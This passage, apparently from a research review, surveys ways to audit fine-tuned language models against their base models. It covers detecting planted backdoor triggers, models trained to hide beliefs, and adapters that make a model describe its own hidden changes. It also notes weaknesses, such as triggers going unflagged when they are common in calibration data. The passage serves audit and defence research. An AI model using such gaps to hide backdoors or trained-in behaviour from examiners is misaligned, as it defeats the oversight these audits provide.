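In one poisoned model, a single direction from layer 4 separated harmful prompts with the trigger from those without it, the kind of distinction that first-token KL had missed. The paper's summary gives 93% to 100% for triggers, which leaves out the 67% result. The researchers think this model did worse because its trigger words, such as "2024" and "OpenAI", also occurred in the ordinary conversations. Other trigger words gave a much better result. The software treats a trigger as normal if it is already common when the software sets its ranges.

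An audit, by contrast, can only find behaviour that occurs in the conversations. The researchers ran a million conversations through the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, GPT-5.1 read the ten conversations with the highest cosines and the ten with the lowest, and wrote a short label. In Qwen, 26 labels mentioned emoji, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama.

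They then gave the models 50 prompts for which emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The result supports the finding about Qwen, but the number of labels doesn't explain why OLMo used emoji so much more than Llama. The test also compares the three finished models with one another, so the researchers would have to compare Qwen with its own base to show that its instruction training caused the habit.

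OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could check the labels against it. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the sampled data, and three directions had labels that mentioned them. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7%, but no direction had a political label. The researchers suggest that some data hardly changes a model's behaviour. They may be right, but then an examiner can't conclude from a missing label that the developer didn't train on the subject.

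### Training a model to describe its own changes

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) try to get the modified model to describe its own change. They made 4,760 small adapters for one base model. Each adapter made the model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only after a secret three-digit code. They then trained another adapter on 4,660 of these. With this adapter added, a modified model should name its hidden topic when asked what topic it was trained on.

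On the 100 remaining topics, the answers for Qwen3-4B scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the truth. Answers from asking the modified model directly scored 1.21, and answers from asking it 20 varied questions scored 1.38. The method still scored about 4.6 when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger. It also worked on adapters of higher rank than those it was trained on, and on full fine-tunes of Gemma3-4B, but less well on full fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B.

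Goel and colleagues trained the describing adapter to report the trigger code instead of the topic, and it got none of 100 codes right in any of five models. They suspect that this task is harder in principle. A program can check a password without containing it in readable form, and a model may detect its trigger in a similar way.

A describing adapter also needs to have been trained on similar changes. A second adapter, trained on models that had learned to write news stories about a single event, scored 4.22 at summarising the event. On hidden topics it scored 1.22, no better than asking directly. The topic adapter did just as badly on news. An examiner who uses such an adapter on a checkpoint of unknown origin could therefore get a fluent but wrong answer.

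### Topic, purpose and method

All of these approaches are better at identifying the subject of a modification than the training method used to make it. WeightWatch flagged planted triggers at similar rates whether they came from adapters, full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The describing adapter learned only from rank-one changes but also named topics in higher-rank changes. A signal that stays the same across methods helps an examiner find the topic but not identify the method.

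The tokens sometimes hint at the kind of training data. In a Llama model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, Kocher and colleagues found that the scores of "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay" rose most. This suggests training on reasoning, but it would be weak evidence that the developer copied another model's reasoning, since reinforcement learning that rewards long reasoning might raise the scores of the same words.

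Knowing the topic doesn't show how the model treats it. Kocher and colleagues also examined a model trained to give hints about the word "smile" without ever using it, and the scores of "selfies" and "photographs" rose. The same scores could plausibly rise in a model trained to promote smiling. If "insulin" came up for the unlabelled checkpoint, the examiner would still have to ask both models about insulin to find out whether the new answers are better, worse or dangerous.

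### From narrow fine-tunes to broad post-training

Most of the successes come from variants that researchers made to test these methods, often by training on thousands of texts about one subject. Minder and colleagues warn that such variants are poor stand-ins for ordinary ones. They found little or no readable trace when they applied their method to broad chat training. Training on a single professional field, which is closer to what companies do, left a trace that was weaker than in the test variants but still partly readable.

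Some other results are more encouraging. The token counts still worked when two thirds of the training texts were ordinary web text, and they revealed many of the 52 beliefs in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model even though it had been trained to hide them. WeightWatch reports a habit in Qwen that had apparently not been documented before. But both token-count results involved planted information, and the models trained partly on web text had learned just a few facts about one subject.

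The methods therefore seem most useful for a narrow change to a well-known model, as many published variants are. If the unlabelled checkpoint is Base A's instruct version with extra training on one subject, the examiner has a good chance of finding that subject. If a company retrained Base A on hundreds of tasks and may have included a small amount of unusual data, finding no sign of that data is weak evidence that there was none. A realistic test would hide one known behaviour in this kind of broad training and give the model to auditors who don't know what to look for.
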